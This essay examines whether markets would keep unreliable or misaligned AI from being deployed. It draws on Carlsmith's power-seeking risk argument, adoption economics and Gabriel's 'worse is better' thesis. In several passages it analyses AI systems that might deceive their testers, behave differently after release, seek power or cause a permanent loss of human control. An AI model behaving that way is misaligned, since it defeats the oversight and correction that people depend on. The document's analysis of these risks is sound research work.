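# Market tolerance of unreliable software and technologies as a precedent for AI

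## The claim that unreliable AI would not be deployed

Market tolerance of unreliable technology is the willingness of people and firms to buy, sell and keep using products they know will sometimes fail. Software companies sell programs with known bugs, early motorists bought cars that broke down and killed people, and people consult chatbots that present false statements as fact. These examples are relevant to a common argument that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that was unreliable or pursued the wrong goals would never get the chance to do serious damage, because nobody would deploy it.

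In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) gives one of the strongest versions of the argument, though he ends up rejecting much of it. He points out that a technology can be hard to make safe without many people using unsafe versions of it. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay up, people would stop flying rather than crash constantly. Similarly, in an example he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, if the makers of a house-cleaning robot could not give it the right objectives, they would struggle to sell it at a profit, so it would not end up killing cats in homes across the country. Carlsmith also expected self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they became common, maybe safer than they needed to be, since they could have replaced more dangerous human drivers earlier.

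The argument is persuasive because caution grows with the stakes. A firm whose product kills people faces regulators, bad publicity and lost orders (Carlsmith cites roughly $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing from the 737 MAX crashes), and anyone building a doomsday virus has a strong reason not to release it, since it could kill them too.

If the argument holds, it blocks the case for AI catastrophe at a specific point. Carlsmith breaks that case into six premises, all about the period before 2070:

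1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how power over people works.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and do more than $1 trillion of damage.
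5. The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave these premises rough probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each conditional on the ones before it. Their product is about 5%, but he raised his overall estimate to above 10% in May 2022. If nobody deploys such systems, premise 4 fails and the product is zero, unless a system breaks out of its test environment without anyone's permission, which Carlsmith calls unintentional deployment.

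Some prominent researchers rely on the claim much more than Carlsmith does. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a press event in Paris in June 2023 that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. On Twitter that year, he wrote that if, in the worst case, we find no good way to make such systems safe, "we won't deploy them". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the Twitter remark in the comments on his own post, *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023). Another commenter there distinguished two claims that are easy to confuse: that people will see the threat and stop, and that there is no threat. Anyone who makes the first claim has reason to want good measurements of the danger and institutions that can call a halt.

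In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". They therefore expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control of AI, and they want regulation to reinforce those forces. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that AI's benefits and risks both arise when it is deployed, so deployment is where society has leverage.

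### Failure, reliability and misalignment

"Unreliable" covers several properties that can vary independently. A product's failure rate is how often it does not do what it should, measured as a share of uses or as failures per mile, hour or task. A vending machine that takes the coin and dispenses nothing on one purchase in fifty has a failure rate of 2%. Severity is how much loss one failure causes. The vending machine's customer loses a coin, while a stairlift with a bad brake can break its owner's hip. A buyer needs to know both the failure rate and the severity to judge a product.

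Reliability is how consistently a product does what it should in real use. An umbrella that opens in the shop but turns inside out in the first wind is unreliable. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or an email account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports separate results for their consistency, predictability and robustness, and compares reliability with accuracy, which it treats as a separate property.

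Deployment means moving a system out of development and testing into real use, where it can affect the world. Carlsmith treats it as a single moment for simplicity, though he notes that it often happens by degrees. For example, OpenAI first let a few people use its language model GPT-3, then opened a limited interface that it still controlled.

Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that comes from its objectives rather than from a lack of skill. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. The thief may be excellent at the job. A trading program that misjudges a share price while trying to make money for its owner has failed, but its behaviour was not misaligned. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to draw this line, but it matters here because buyers quickly reject an incompetent system,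 while a competent one with the wrong objectives may look like a very good product.

### Why useful systems get deployed anyway

Carlsmith concedes that people probably won't deliberately deploy a system that blatantly fails to do what they want. A system that cannot follow instructions sensibly, check in when it is uncertain, or refrain from hacking its own reward signal is not worth much to anybody, and even reckless developers will test extensively before they deploy. Systems therefore need some alignment to be useful. GPT-3, for example, seemed to contain a good deal of basic medical knowledge, but users had trouble getting it out, partly because OpenAI had trained the model to predict text rather than to help people.

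Carlsmith worries about systems that behave well in testing but very differently on some input they receive after release. Developers can't try every input in advance, and they don't understand in much depth how their systems work. The world changes, and a system may pick up new knowledge and abilities once it is in use. Unlike an aeroplane, it might also deceive its testers. Carlsmith therefore thinks it plausible that the standards developers apply in testing often can't rule out misbehaviour after release.

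He models the decision to deploy as a rough weighing of expected value. In symbols that are not his, let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of the people deciding, that the system will seek power in unintended ways. Let *G* be the net value to them of deploying it if it behaves well, and *B* the net value if it does not. They deploy when

(1 − *p*) × *G* + *p* × *B*

is greater than the value of their best alternative, such as running more tests or scrapping the project. The argument for calm assumes that *p* is accurate and that *B* is terrible. Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt both. The deciders may underestimate *p* because their tests are weak, because they put little effort into looking, or because they have never met this kind of failure before. And *B* can be positive. A system that will misbehave in its third year can earn money in the first two, and managers may expect the trouble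 to be small, rare or easy to contain.

*G* and *B* also include only the harms that the deciders care about. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where emitters do not bear most of the harm they cause. As more firms and governments become able to build such systems, the chance also grows that at least one of them is overconfident or doesn't care, and a cautious firm may cut corners to keep up with it.

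To illustrate how usefulness encourages people to deploy risky systems, Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and work for food and entertainment. They can design vaccines, clean energy technology and winning political strategies, but they would seize power if the circumstances were right. If a pandemic started, Carlsmith thinks that some people would use the chimps, and that those who refused would lose elections and fall behind their competitors.

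This argument is thin evidence. It shows why people might give in, but not how often they would. Carlsmith seems aware of the problem. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first, without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have raised minimum safety standards. He says that what happens with AI is an empirical matter.

### Three things the claim could mean

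"Unreliable AI would not be deployed" could mean that nobody deploys AI with known failures. It could also mean that nobody deploys AI where they lose more from its failures than they gain from using it, or that failures keep AI out of the most consequential uses until somebody fixes them. People confuse these claims, but the evidence for each is quite different.

Lawyers' use of ChatGPT refutes the blanket claim that unreliable AI would not be deployed. Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), calls heavy use of ChatGPT one of the worst-kept secrets in law. It comes to light when lawyers cite cases that do not exist and have to admit that a chatbot made them up. He cites a 2024 study that put AI adoption among legal professionals at 79%, up from 19%. The defect was already known by then, since Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence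 for Existential Risk from AI*, had described language models as frequently generating false content. LeCun could fairly reply that an invented citation is not what he meant by "not safe", but his claim would then depend on a threshold of severity, which he does not specify in either remark.

The claim about costs is much harder to refute, because it is nearly a truism for a well-informed firm, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because it ignores harm to everyone else. Katja Grace gives two examples in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). In the first, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. They believe that AI systems like this one are gradually disempowering humanity, and this bothers them, but their own choice adds very little to the problem and avoiding it costs $9,900. In the second, someone must decide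 whether to deploy the largest model yet, which they think has a 1% chance of being the dangerous one. If they value humanity's future at ten times their own career, the expected loss from deploying the model is a tenth of a career, while they might lose most of a career by cancelling the project. Both people will be tempted to go ahead, even though they understand the risk and mean no harm.

Only a comparison of cases can show how often deployers suffer when their products fail. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an encouraging case. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the field. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety contributed to success, and they may well be right. But the example covers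 only a handful of companies, and it is still unclear how Tesla will fare. A regulator also revoked Cruise's licence, so the example doesn't show what the market would have done alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's discouraging case is social media. Recommendation algorithms may have done a lot of harm, but the research remains contested, and tracing any particular harm to a particular product is very hard, whereas a car crash has an obvious culprit. They also say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common across industries, citing garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In each, companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of poor safety until regulation stopped them. This history counts against the expectation that companies will keep dangerous AI off the market because releasing it would be bad business.

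The two have better evidence about high-stakes uses. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how quickly each round of testing could expand. They expect organisations to keep giving systems consequential decisions only after they have worked reliably on lesser ones. On this view, a robot that resorts to theft when told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" would not be used again. LeCun makes a similar point in TIME's *Yann LeCun*, saying that nobody would have put a thousand people in the first transatlantic jet without testing it. That is true, but airliners took decades to become very safe, as he says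 himself, and people were flying in them during those decades.

Testing in stages also works only if the tests catch the failure. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after it had done well in internal validation. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in validation the tool was using evidence that a doctor had already recognized the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor use the episode to explain why medicine adopts AI slowly. It is equally an example of a hospital tool that reached patients before anyone fixed it.

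Hadshar describes a case closer to misalignment, a healthcare screening system in use in 2019. Its developers trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. The program had no obvious fault, but it rated Black patients as less sick than white patients even when the Black patients had more chronic conditions, because the health system spent less on Black patients. Hadshar argues that a misspecified goal can do large-scale harm only if it is subtle enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting, and then diverges extremely from what they intended. As of 2023 she knew of no case in which the harm had been catastrophic.

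Another gap in the evidence from slow-moving institutions is that individuals can go around them. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool, but its doctors and patients can start using a chatbot the same day. Alexander argues that much of the real adoption of AI in medicine has happened this way.

Besides testing before release, Narayanan and Kapoor count on audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system can access. In their 2025 guide, they say that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem particularly hard. Their disagreement with Carlsmith is about how well good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones. They expect a system with bad objectives to reveal them even when sent to buy paperclips, whereas Carlsmith expects the dangerous systems to buy the paperclips legitimately and go on to bigger jobs.

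## When a failure-prone product is worth using

Carlsmith's weighing of expected value concerns the people who decide whether to release a system. Somebody also has to want it, and the user's decision comes down to a similar sum. Suppose that a successful use of a product is worth *b* to the user, after its price. The product's failure rate is *q*, and each failure that nobody catches costs the user *L*. The user's best alternative, which may be another product, doing the job by hand or not doing it at all, is worth *u*. Someone who uses the product without checking its results gets, on average,

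(1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × *L*

per use, and the product is worth using if this is more than *u*. Solving for *q* gives the tolerable failure rate, the highest failure rate at which the product still beats the alternative:

(*b* − *u*) / (*b* + *L*)

If *u* is zero and a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the tolerable failure rate is 50%. Someone curious about a singing bird may be happy with an app that names the wrong species almost half the time. If a failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A translation app that garbles 2% of sentences is therefore worth using to read menus but not to read the dose on a medicine bottle.

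*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) applies nearly the same calculation to AI agents. It also subtracts for the time a task takes, including supervision, and for the inconvenience of switching to the agent and back. Its model assumes that people eventually adopt an agent for a task if and only if it leaves them better off than what they did before.

### Checking the results

Most users can do something about failures before they cause harm. Let *c* be the checking cost, meaning the time or money spent looking for failures on each use. Checking catches a share *d* of them, and each one caught costs *r* to redo. The value of a use is then

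(1 − *q*) × *b* − *q* × [(1 − *d*) × *L* + *d* × *r*] − *c*

Take a bookkeeper whose software prepares invoices and gets one in ten wrong. A correct invoice saves her $20, and a wrong one that reaches the customer costs her $200. If she sends them all out unread, she gains 0.9 × $20 and loses 0.1 × $200, so she is $2 worse off per invoice and should stop using the software. Now suppose she spends $3 worth of her time reading each invoice, catches nine in ten of the errors and spends $5 redoing each one. Her gain is $18, minus $2.45 for errors, minus $3 for reading, which leaves $12.55 per invoice. (This is slightly harsh on checking, because it counts nothing for the invoices she corrects. If those were worth $20 each too, she would gain $14.35.)

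Checking raises the failure rate she can tolerate from about 9% to about 38%, even though the software is no better. Below a failure rate of about 1.7%, she does best to send every invoice out unread, because reading one costs $3, which is more than she saves by catching errors.

These switches are abrupt, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that such decisions generally are. In its model, a worker chooses how often to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check its output. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best choice is nearly always to hand over all of them or none. A small improvement in the AI, or in the worker's ability to spot errors, can therefore move someone from doing everything by hand to handing everything over. If real users behave at all like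 this, a product can improve for years while few people use it, then spread quickly while it still fails fairly often.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a version of the checking formula to measured data. *GDPval* had experienced professionals compare AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks. The experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The researchers used these times to estimate the speed of an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job themselves unless the model's version is better. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so an expert using it would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. GPT-5 won 39%, which gave 1.12 times the normal speed.

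On these figures, a model breaks even at a win rate of about 28%. It could lose to the expert on roughly seven tasks in ten and still save time, because reviewing its work took much less time than doing the job. Both models are now out of date. Losing a comparison is also a mild failure, since graders found many of GPT-5's losing outputs usable. The calculation assumes that reviewers never miss anything.

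### Which uses people choose

People who reason this way will use a faulty product mainly where its failures do little harm or are easy to catch. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports 13 interviews with junior software developers, who said they decided whether to use AI mainly by whether they could check the result. The deadline and the complexity of the task mattered less. One developer made an exception and let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the error, and the team had to roll back operations.

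Severity seems to matter in the same way, at least in what people say. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026) reports a September 2024 survey of adults in four English-speaking countries. Of the 170 who answered both questions, 24.1% called accuracy extremely important in the AI tools they used for work, and 8.8% said the same of tools for their personal lives. The survey is small and measures opinions, and people who call accuracy extremely important may still use an AI's answer without reading it.

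How hard it is to check a result depends on the task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that people can check a mathematical proof or a predicted protein structure without understanding how the AI arrived at it. It contrasts these with the drug thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects. People took thalidomide anyway, which counts against the idea that users avoid what they can't check.

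How hard it is to check a product's output also depends on the user. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that patchy internet connections, expensive mobile data and paywalled journals all make it harder to verify a chatbot's answer, so the same chatbot can be worth using in one place and not in another. The design of the product matters too. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI models on document work of the kind that financial firms do every day. When a tool didn't indicate its confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and had to check all of its output. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and in 17 of 20 set-ups the remaining errors stayed within 1%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 96.2% to 94.8%.

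Data on actual use fit this account less well. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) analysed a dataset of four million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found that 5% of work tasks accounted for 59% of use. The most heavily used tasks scored higher than the least used on complexity and on the importance of the decisions involved, so people were not giving Claude only trivial jobs. But the correlations are weak, and the tasks were scored by another AI model. Use correlated most strongly with generating ideas, which is complex work where a bad result usually wastes only the time it takes to read it.

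### The alternative fails too

So far *u* has been zero, but the alternative to a faulty product is usually another faulty product or a fallible person. Suppose that the alternative has a failure rate of *q*₀, brings the same benefits and losses, and costs *k* more per use. If the user checks neither, the tolerable failure rate becomes

*q*₀ + *k* / (*b* + *L*)

If the bookkeeper could pay an agency that gets 4% of invoices wrong and costs $11 more per invoice than the software, she should accept software that gets up to 9% wrong. If a wrong invoice cost her $20,000, the same saving would justify only about 0.05 percentage points of extra failures. When severity is high, a lower price hardly makes up for extra failures, so the product has to fail about as rarely as whatever it replaces. This standard can still be quite low if the thing being replaced fails often. Carlsmith's point that self-driving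 cars could have replaced human drivers before becoming very safe depends on how often human drivers crash.

In one experiment, management consultants worked faster with GPT-4 but made more errors. The experimenters had chosen a task that they knew GPT-4 did badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that using GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 errors per hundred tasks, so it was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that tradeoff.

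### Why an average failure rate is not enough

Two products with the same failure rate can be worth very different amounts, partly because one product's failures can be more severe. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which tests AI systems as shoppers, notes that a system can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more expensive.

Failures also cluster. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans compares an AI system to a bridge with unevenly spaced supports. Half of its spans are 2 metres long and safe, and the other half are 8 metres long and sag dangerously. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate an average of up to 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though its published average is within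 that limit.

A product that is too unreliable to use blindly can still be well worth having for people who have learned which tasks it does well, since they can use it for those and avoid the rest. A lower average failure rate does not guarantee more users, because people may prefer a product that fails more often if they can predict when it will fail.

### What people pay for reliability

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a higher failure rate lowers what people will pay. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone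 who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, it is best to bid exactly what you think the chance is worth.

The average bids were 27 cents after one error in ten, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Someone who expected the same error rate to continue and cared only about average winnings would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents. Each extra error therefore lowered the tool's expected value by 5 cents but the average bid by only about 1.5 cents. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no clear difference, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to put people off more.

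People do pay for reliability, but in this experiment they paid much less than it was worth. Cutting the failure rate from 50% to 10% increased average winnings by 80% but average bids by less than a third. A company with customers like these would have a weak incentive to fix its product. Some of the gap is reasonable, though. Ten attempts is not much evidence, and participants had to write their own instructions, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool. They also stood to lose only a few cents, and might respond far more strongly if a failure could cost them their savings.

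### Buying without knowing the failure rate

Participants in that experiment saw the tool's record before they bid. Buyers often have no such record and learn how often a product fails only by using it. Economists call such products experience goods. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars to show how hidden quality can damage a market. Sellers know whether their car is a lemon (a bad car) but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and people with good cars prefer to keep them.

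In Akerlof's numerical model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5 times *x* to a buyer, so if buyers had enough money, every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then 0.5, which makes the average car worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best remaining cars then leave the market too. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no cars are sold.

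Hidden failure rates can therefore keep good products from selling and help bad ones sell. Akerlof lists institutions that reduce this problem. A guarantee moves the loss from a failure to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers punish the maker by not buying from it again. Licensing sets a minimum standard in trades such as medicine and law.

A demonstration is a poor substitute for any of these. Of the 72 combinations of model, tool design and task that Ahuja tested, 57 could get everything right on one run of one case, which is roughly what a buyer sees in a sales meeting. Only 32 met Ahuja's standard for real use, which includes 99% accuracy over repeated runs and identical answers to identical inputs.

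Measuring a low failure rate reliably takes a large sample. In one of Lijo's examples, checking a piece of work takes five minutes and fixing an error takes ten, but a missed error takes ten hours to deal with. The user should stop checking only if the failure rate is below about 0.85%. To be 95% confident of that, they would have to check 352 pieces of work and find no errors.

Misjudging a product's failure rate can waste time or let errors through. Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs in which 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The experiment is not evidence about people, but anyone who decides how much to check by weighing the effort against the harm from errors would be vulnerable to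 the same mistake. Overestimating reliability can also be worse than underestimating it. Lijo calculates that when an error takes five minutes to find, believing a product to be ten times more reliable than it is wastes up to 33.5 minutes per task, while believing it to be ten times less reliable wastes 7.

Users are especially likely to misjudge large losses that happen rarely. Suppose a product fails once in 1,000 uses, and a failure does 5,000 times as much harm as the benefit of a success, *b*. The average loss is about 4*b* per use, yet someone who tries the product 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Analysts can make the same mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that their estimates of time saved leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Graders classed about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or at most about one task in 55. If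 reviewers missed a tenth of those, the time saved by using GPT-5 would disappear once each missed mistake did harm equivalent to more than about 400 hours of an expert's time. Insulting a customer probably does less harm than that, but a wrong diagnosis could easily do more.

Even a user who estimates all of this correctly may ignore losses to other people. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker can gain by handing tasks to an AI system when doing so leaves the employer worse off.

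## The "worse is better" thesis on why flawed software spreads

A user comparing the programs on offer can find that a flawed one is worth having, but that comparison doesn't explain why the flawed program so often reaches users first, or why a better-made rival fails to replace it later. The best-known explanation from inside the software industry is "worse is better", the thesis that software which is simple to build, though incomplete, spreads more widely than software designed to be right.

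Richard Gabriel came up with "worse is better" in 1989 as a joke. He ran Lucid, a company that sold tools for Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers, and the Lisp business was going badly. Someone at Lucid asked him why people thought the Unix operating system and its programming language, C, were better than Lisp. He answered that worse is better, and then tried to invent an argument for it. When he presented the argument at Cambridge in March 1990, the first people to speak from the floor attacked it. About a year later, a new employee, Jamie Zawinski, found the text on Gabriel's computer and sent part of it to friends, who sent it to theirs. Soon Gabriel was getting about ten requests a day for the paper.

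### Two schools of design

In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel contrasts two schools of software design, the MIT approach, which he also calls "the right thing", and the New Jersey approach, named after the state where Bell Labs produced Unix. Both schools want software to be simple, correct, consistent and complete. They disagree about what to give up when these qualities conflict, and about whether simplicity matters more in the implementation (the code inside the program) or in the interface (the part that users and other programmers deal with).

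| Quality | MIT approach | New Jersey approach |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Matters more in the interface than in the implementation | Matters most of all, and more in the implementation than in the interface |
| Correctness | No visible errors at all | No visible errors, but being simple is slightly better than being correct |
| Consistency | As important as correctness, and worth a little simplicity and completeness | Can give way to simplicity, though dropping rare cases is better still |
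| Completeness | Must cover every case that people can reasonably expect | Gives way to any other quality, and must do so when it threatens a simple implementation |

Gabriel admits that he caricatured the New Jersey approach to make it look obviously bad. He then argues that software built this way survives better anyway.

He illustrates the difference with a story about an interrupted system call. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, often for a slow job such as reading from a disk. If an interrupt arrives during the job, perhaps because the user has pressed control-C, the operating system has to save the program's position so it can resume later. But the saved position doesn't record how much of the job was done.

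ITS, an operating system from MIT, dealt with this by returning the program to the point just before the call, so that the program would make the call again when it resumed. Programmers never had to think about it, but the solution took dozens of pages of difficult code. In Unix, the call ended and returned an error code, so programmers had to check after each call whether it had worked and, if not, try again. In the story, a programmer from MIT complains that this makes the interface complicated. The Unix programmer replies that the implementation is simple and that this matters more.

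In effect, the designers of Unix left the checking to everyone who wrote programs for it, and many of them didn't do it. Gabriel (1996), in *Money Through Innovation Reconsidered*, says that many Unix programs were incorrect and would crash after an interrupt. He adds that Unix has outlasted ITS.

### How the simpler system spreads

Gabriel argues that a small, simple program spreads because it is easy to port (adapt to a different kind of machine) and doesn't need much memory or speed. Half of all computers are always smaller or slower than the median, so a program that runs well on them has a far larger potential audience than one that needs the best hardware. He estimated that early Unix and C gave people about 50% to 80% of what they wanted from an operating system and a programming language. He reasoned that if that was enough, Unix and C would turn up everywhere. He thought they had,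 and called them "the ultimate computer viruses".

Once the software has spread, its users get used to something less than ideal. They still want it to improve, and there are enough of them to make the work worthwhile, so it gradually approaches 90% of the right thing. Gabriel says that in 1987 Lisp compilers (programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run) were about as good as C compilers, but that many more experts wanted to improve the C ones.

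Meanwhile, the people building the right thing haven't finished. Gabriel describes two ways this goes wrong. With a big system such as Common Lisp, developers spend 80% of the effort on the last 20% of the functions, and the result runs well only on the most advanced machines. A small and elegant system such as Scheme, another version of Lisp, takes a very long time to design, and hardly anyone can make it run fast.

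The delay hurts the complete system because the simple one keeps improving. Suppose the simple system comes out with 50% of what people want and gains 8 percentage points a year, while the complete system takes another five years to finish. By then the simple system has 90%, so people who switch to the complete one gain only 10 points for retraining and rewriting their programs, instead of the 50 they would have gained at the start. Gabriel mentions another advantage in his 1996 chapter: improvements made after release tend to be the ones users want, not the ones developers think they ought to want.

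### What "worse" means

Gabriel mostly uses "worse" to mean software that does less and takes more work to use correctly, though people often cite the thesis as if it showed that buggy products win. The thesis is mainly about incomplete products, such as a pocket calculator without a square root key, rather than unreliable ones, such as a calculator that sometimes adds wrongly. In 1996 Gabriel wrote that a worse-is-better program should be free of bugs, even if its developers have to leave out features. He preferred an "underfeatured product that is rock solid, fast, and small" to one that met an expert's full requirements. He also described the mainstream customer as someone who avoids risk and doesn't want to debug a company's product for it.

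He isn't entirely consistent. His original text puts simplicity slightly ahead of correctness, and the interrupted call caused real crashes. In the 1996 chapter he also says that Microsoft won by releasing "junk with a core good idea" and then improving it repeatedly. The thesis therefore gives only a little support to the broader statement about buggy products. It suggests that a fault can remain if removing it would make the software much harder to build and users can work around it. It doesn't imply that faults help a product spread, or that people will adopt a program that fails at its main job.

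Gabriel says that the first version of a product "has to be basically good". He writes that it would be a mistake to conclude from C's success that it was the right language for AI software, because half a solution has to be basically right, and C was not basically right for AI.

The later history of AI software only partly supports Gabriel. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, is mostly written in C++, a descendant of C. But the researchers who use it generally write in Python, which hides most of the details that C makes programmers handle. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, list "worse is better" as one of their four design principles. They prefer a simple but slightly incomplete solution to a comprehensive one that is hard to maintain, because the time they save lets them keep up with a fast-moving field. But they reject Gabriel's advice to leave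 the hard work to the user. They want the toolkit to handle complexity internally, which is the MIT priority, and they accept a more complicated implementation to make it fast.

The condition that software be basically good also makes the thesis hard to test. Gabriel offers no way to tell in advance whether a product meets it, so a believer can wait to see whether a product spreads before saying whether it was basically good. The condition also depends on what users can see, so it would not exclude the AI systems that worry Carlsmith, whose faults may appear only after release.

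### Gabriel against himself

Gabriel wrote one of the harshest attacks on his own thesis, *Worse is Better is Worse*, under the pseudonym "Nickieben Bourbaki." In it, Bourbaki poses as a childhood friend who is correcting Gabriel for his own good. Gabriel says he wrote the piece in the winter of 1991–92. People often date it to 2000, probably because that year appears at the foot of each page in the copy on his website.

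Bourbaki's most damaging objection is that the two schools never competed. Unix first spread on the PDP-11, a cheap minicomputer whose main alternative operating system, RT-11, was "vastly worse". The systems Gabriel admired ran on the PDP-10, which cost far more and sold to different people. Even the VAX, the PDP-11's larger successor, cost about a fifth as much as a PDP-10. Buyers chose a machine they could afford and took the best operating system available for it. On this account, Unix was the right thing for its machine and spread because the machine was popular.

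Bourbaki also doubts that the MIT solution to the interrupted call was right. By his count it took about a hundred pages of code, with many places where a small slip could cause serious errors. A short routine with a warning not to press control-C might well cause less trouble. If so, the simple design could have been more reliable in practice, even though its interface was worse. His last complaint is that it is "corrosive" to teach students to aim for half of what they could achieve.

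*Is Worse Really Better?*, which Gabriel wrote under his own name later in 1992, made the argument more explicitly evolutionary. It argued that a system has an advantage over its rivals if it occupies a large territory and shapes its surroundings before they appear. Gabriel predicted that C++ would become the leading language for object-oriented programming, which organises code around objects combining data with the operations on them, although many people thought languages such as Smalltalk were vastly better. He called the prospect "chilling". In 2000 he reported that C++ was still the language of choice.

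His best reply to the charge that there was no contest is the 1996 chapter's comparison of C++ with Modula-3, a cleaner language. Both were free and ran on many kinds of computer, so price and hardware can't easily explain why only C++ succeeded. But Modula-3 had a mediocre compiler and no programming environment, and nobody had written a popular program in it. Those are good reasons to choose C++, so even this comparison doesn't clearly show a worse product beating a better one.

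Gabriel wrote two position papers with opposite conclusions for a conference panel in 2000. In the first, *Back to the Future: Is Worse (Still) Better?*, he complains that "the good drives out the excellent". To please more people, a product has to appeal to what they have in common, which Gabriel thinks becomes baser as the audience grows. He also says that a NASA panel picked the Deep Space 1 probe's software, written in Common Lisp, for an award, but a senior official refused to allow the award unless the code was rewritten in C. If the story is accurate, C was by then protected from competition by its reputation, whatever its merits.

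The other paper, *Back to the Future: Worse (Still) is Better!*, defends C and C++ because they let programmers control a program's size and speed in detail. It argues that Lisp and Smalltalk are good for building mock-ups quickly, but that good software needs slow, careful work. Gabriel has since written that he still can't decide. One paper attributes the success of C++ to mediocrity and the other to craftsmanship, so a product's success alone is weak evidence of its quality.

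Jim Waldo, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, made a similar point in 2003. C produced faster code than Lisp, was easier to learn and to use in a team, and ran on cheaper machines, so it was the better product for people who cared about those things. Waldo says the same of VHS, the videotape format that beat Betamax despite its poorer picture. VHS tapes held longer programmes, the recorders cost less, and several companies made them. He thinks the slogan "worse is better" does harm because it gives developers an excuse for shoddy work and lets them tell themselves that customers won't pay for anything better.

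Gabriel had already conceded much of this. In 1996 he wrote that anyone who calls a system inferior is judging only part of it, or only some of its uses, and that users of programming languages don't value mathematical cleanliness. So the two mostly disagree about the word "worse". Both accept that customers gave up some qualities that experts prized in return for speed, convenience and a lower price. The market would keep unreliable AI out of use only if customers valued reliability more than those buyers valued the qualities they gave up.

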